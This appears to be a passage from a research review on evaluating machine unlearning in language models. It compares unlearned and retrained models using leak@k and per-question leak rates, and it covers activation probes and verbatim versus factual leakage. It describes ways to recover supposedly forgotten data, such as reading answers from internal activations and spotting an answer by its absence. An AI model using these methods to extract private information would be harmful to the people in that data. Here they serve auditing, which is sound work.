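Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that unlearning should mean matching a model retrained without the forget set. They use "suppression" for the different goal of making sure a model never reveals a fact, even one it could learn from other data. RULE's 4.1 per cent is better than the reference's 62.2 per cent for suppression, but it is far too low for unlearning.

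An unlearned model can reveal the removed answer by never giving it. If a model knows nothing about an author and guesses among ten genres with equal probability, the chance that a particular genre is missing from 128 answers is about 1 in 700,000. A genre that never appears is therefore probably the one the developer removed. Reisizadeh and colleagues did not test RULE for this. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) describes a suitable control, which puts new invented authors into the forget-set questions. A tester can then check whether refusals and other odd answers are more common for the removed authors than for the invented ones.

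The comparison should use the same questions, decoding settings, scoring and number of samples (k) for both models, and look at each question separately. If the unlearned model gives the right answer in 34 of 200 samples and the reference model in 30, there is no evidence of a leak. If the reference model never gives it, there is strong evidence of one. A large k can hide a difference between the models. With leak rates of 20 and 5 per cent per answer, both have more than a 99 per cent chance of leaking at least once in 128 attempts, so the per-answer rate is more informative.

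One retrained model may not be enough as a reference. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that such a reference depends on one training recipe, and that other models trained on the retained data would be equally valid. Using several would show how much their answers vary. When retraining costs too much, Yoon and colleagues suggest using the best available substitute, such as a checkpoint from before the model saw the forget set, and stating its limits.

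An unlearned model may still hold traces of the data it was meant to forget, even if its outputs match those of a model retrained without that data. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* trained small decoders to read answers from a model's internal activations. When asked for the year of a stag party, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but a decoder at an earlier layer produced the correct answer, 2005. A decoder can also guess a year, so the retrained model would need the same test. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) recommends comparing an unlearned model's internal representations with those of a retrained one.

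### Short answers and long passages

Tests of 50-token suffixes on OLMo 2 showed that guessing matters much less for verbatim text. The retrained models of Wu and colleagues also reproduced almost none of the removed passages, so a long match from an unlearned model needs a much smaller correction for guessing than a correct bus number does.

A model can also stop reproducing a passage verbatim but keep the facts in it. In the 2026 tests on MUSE news, NPO scored 0.3 on verbatim continuation with greedy decoding and 41.3 on questions about the removed articles. The first score may matter most for copyright, and the second for privacy, for example if an article contained someone's address.

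Reisizadeh and colleagues applied leak@k to questions, not to the passages themselves. For an exact passage, a tester with the weights can calculate leak@k without sampling, by putting the extraction probability into the formula for attempts. For near-verbatim matches, the tester can run a beam search and add up the probabilities of the close matches it finds, which gives a lower bound on the total probability.
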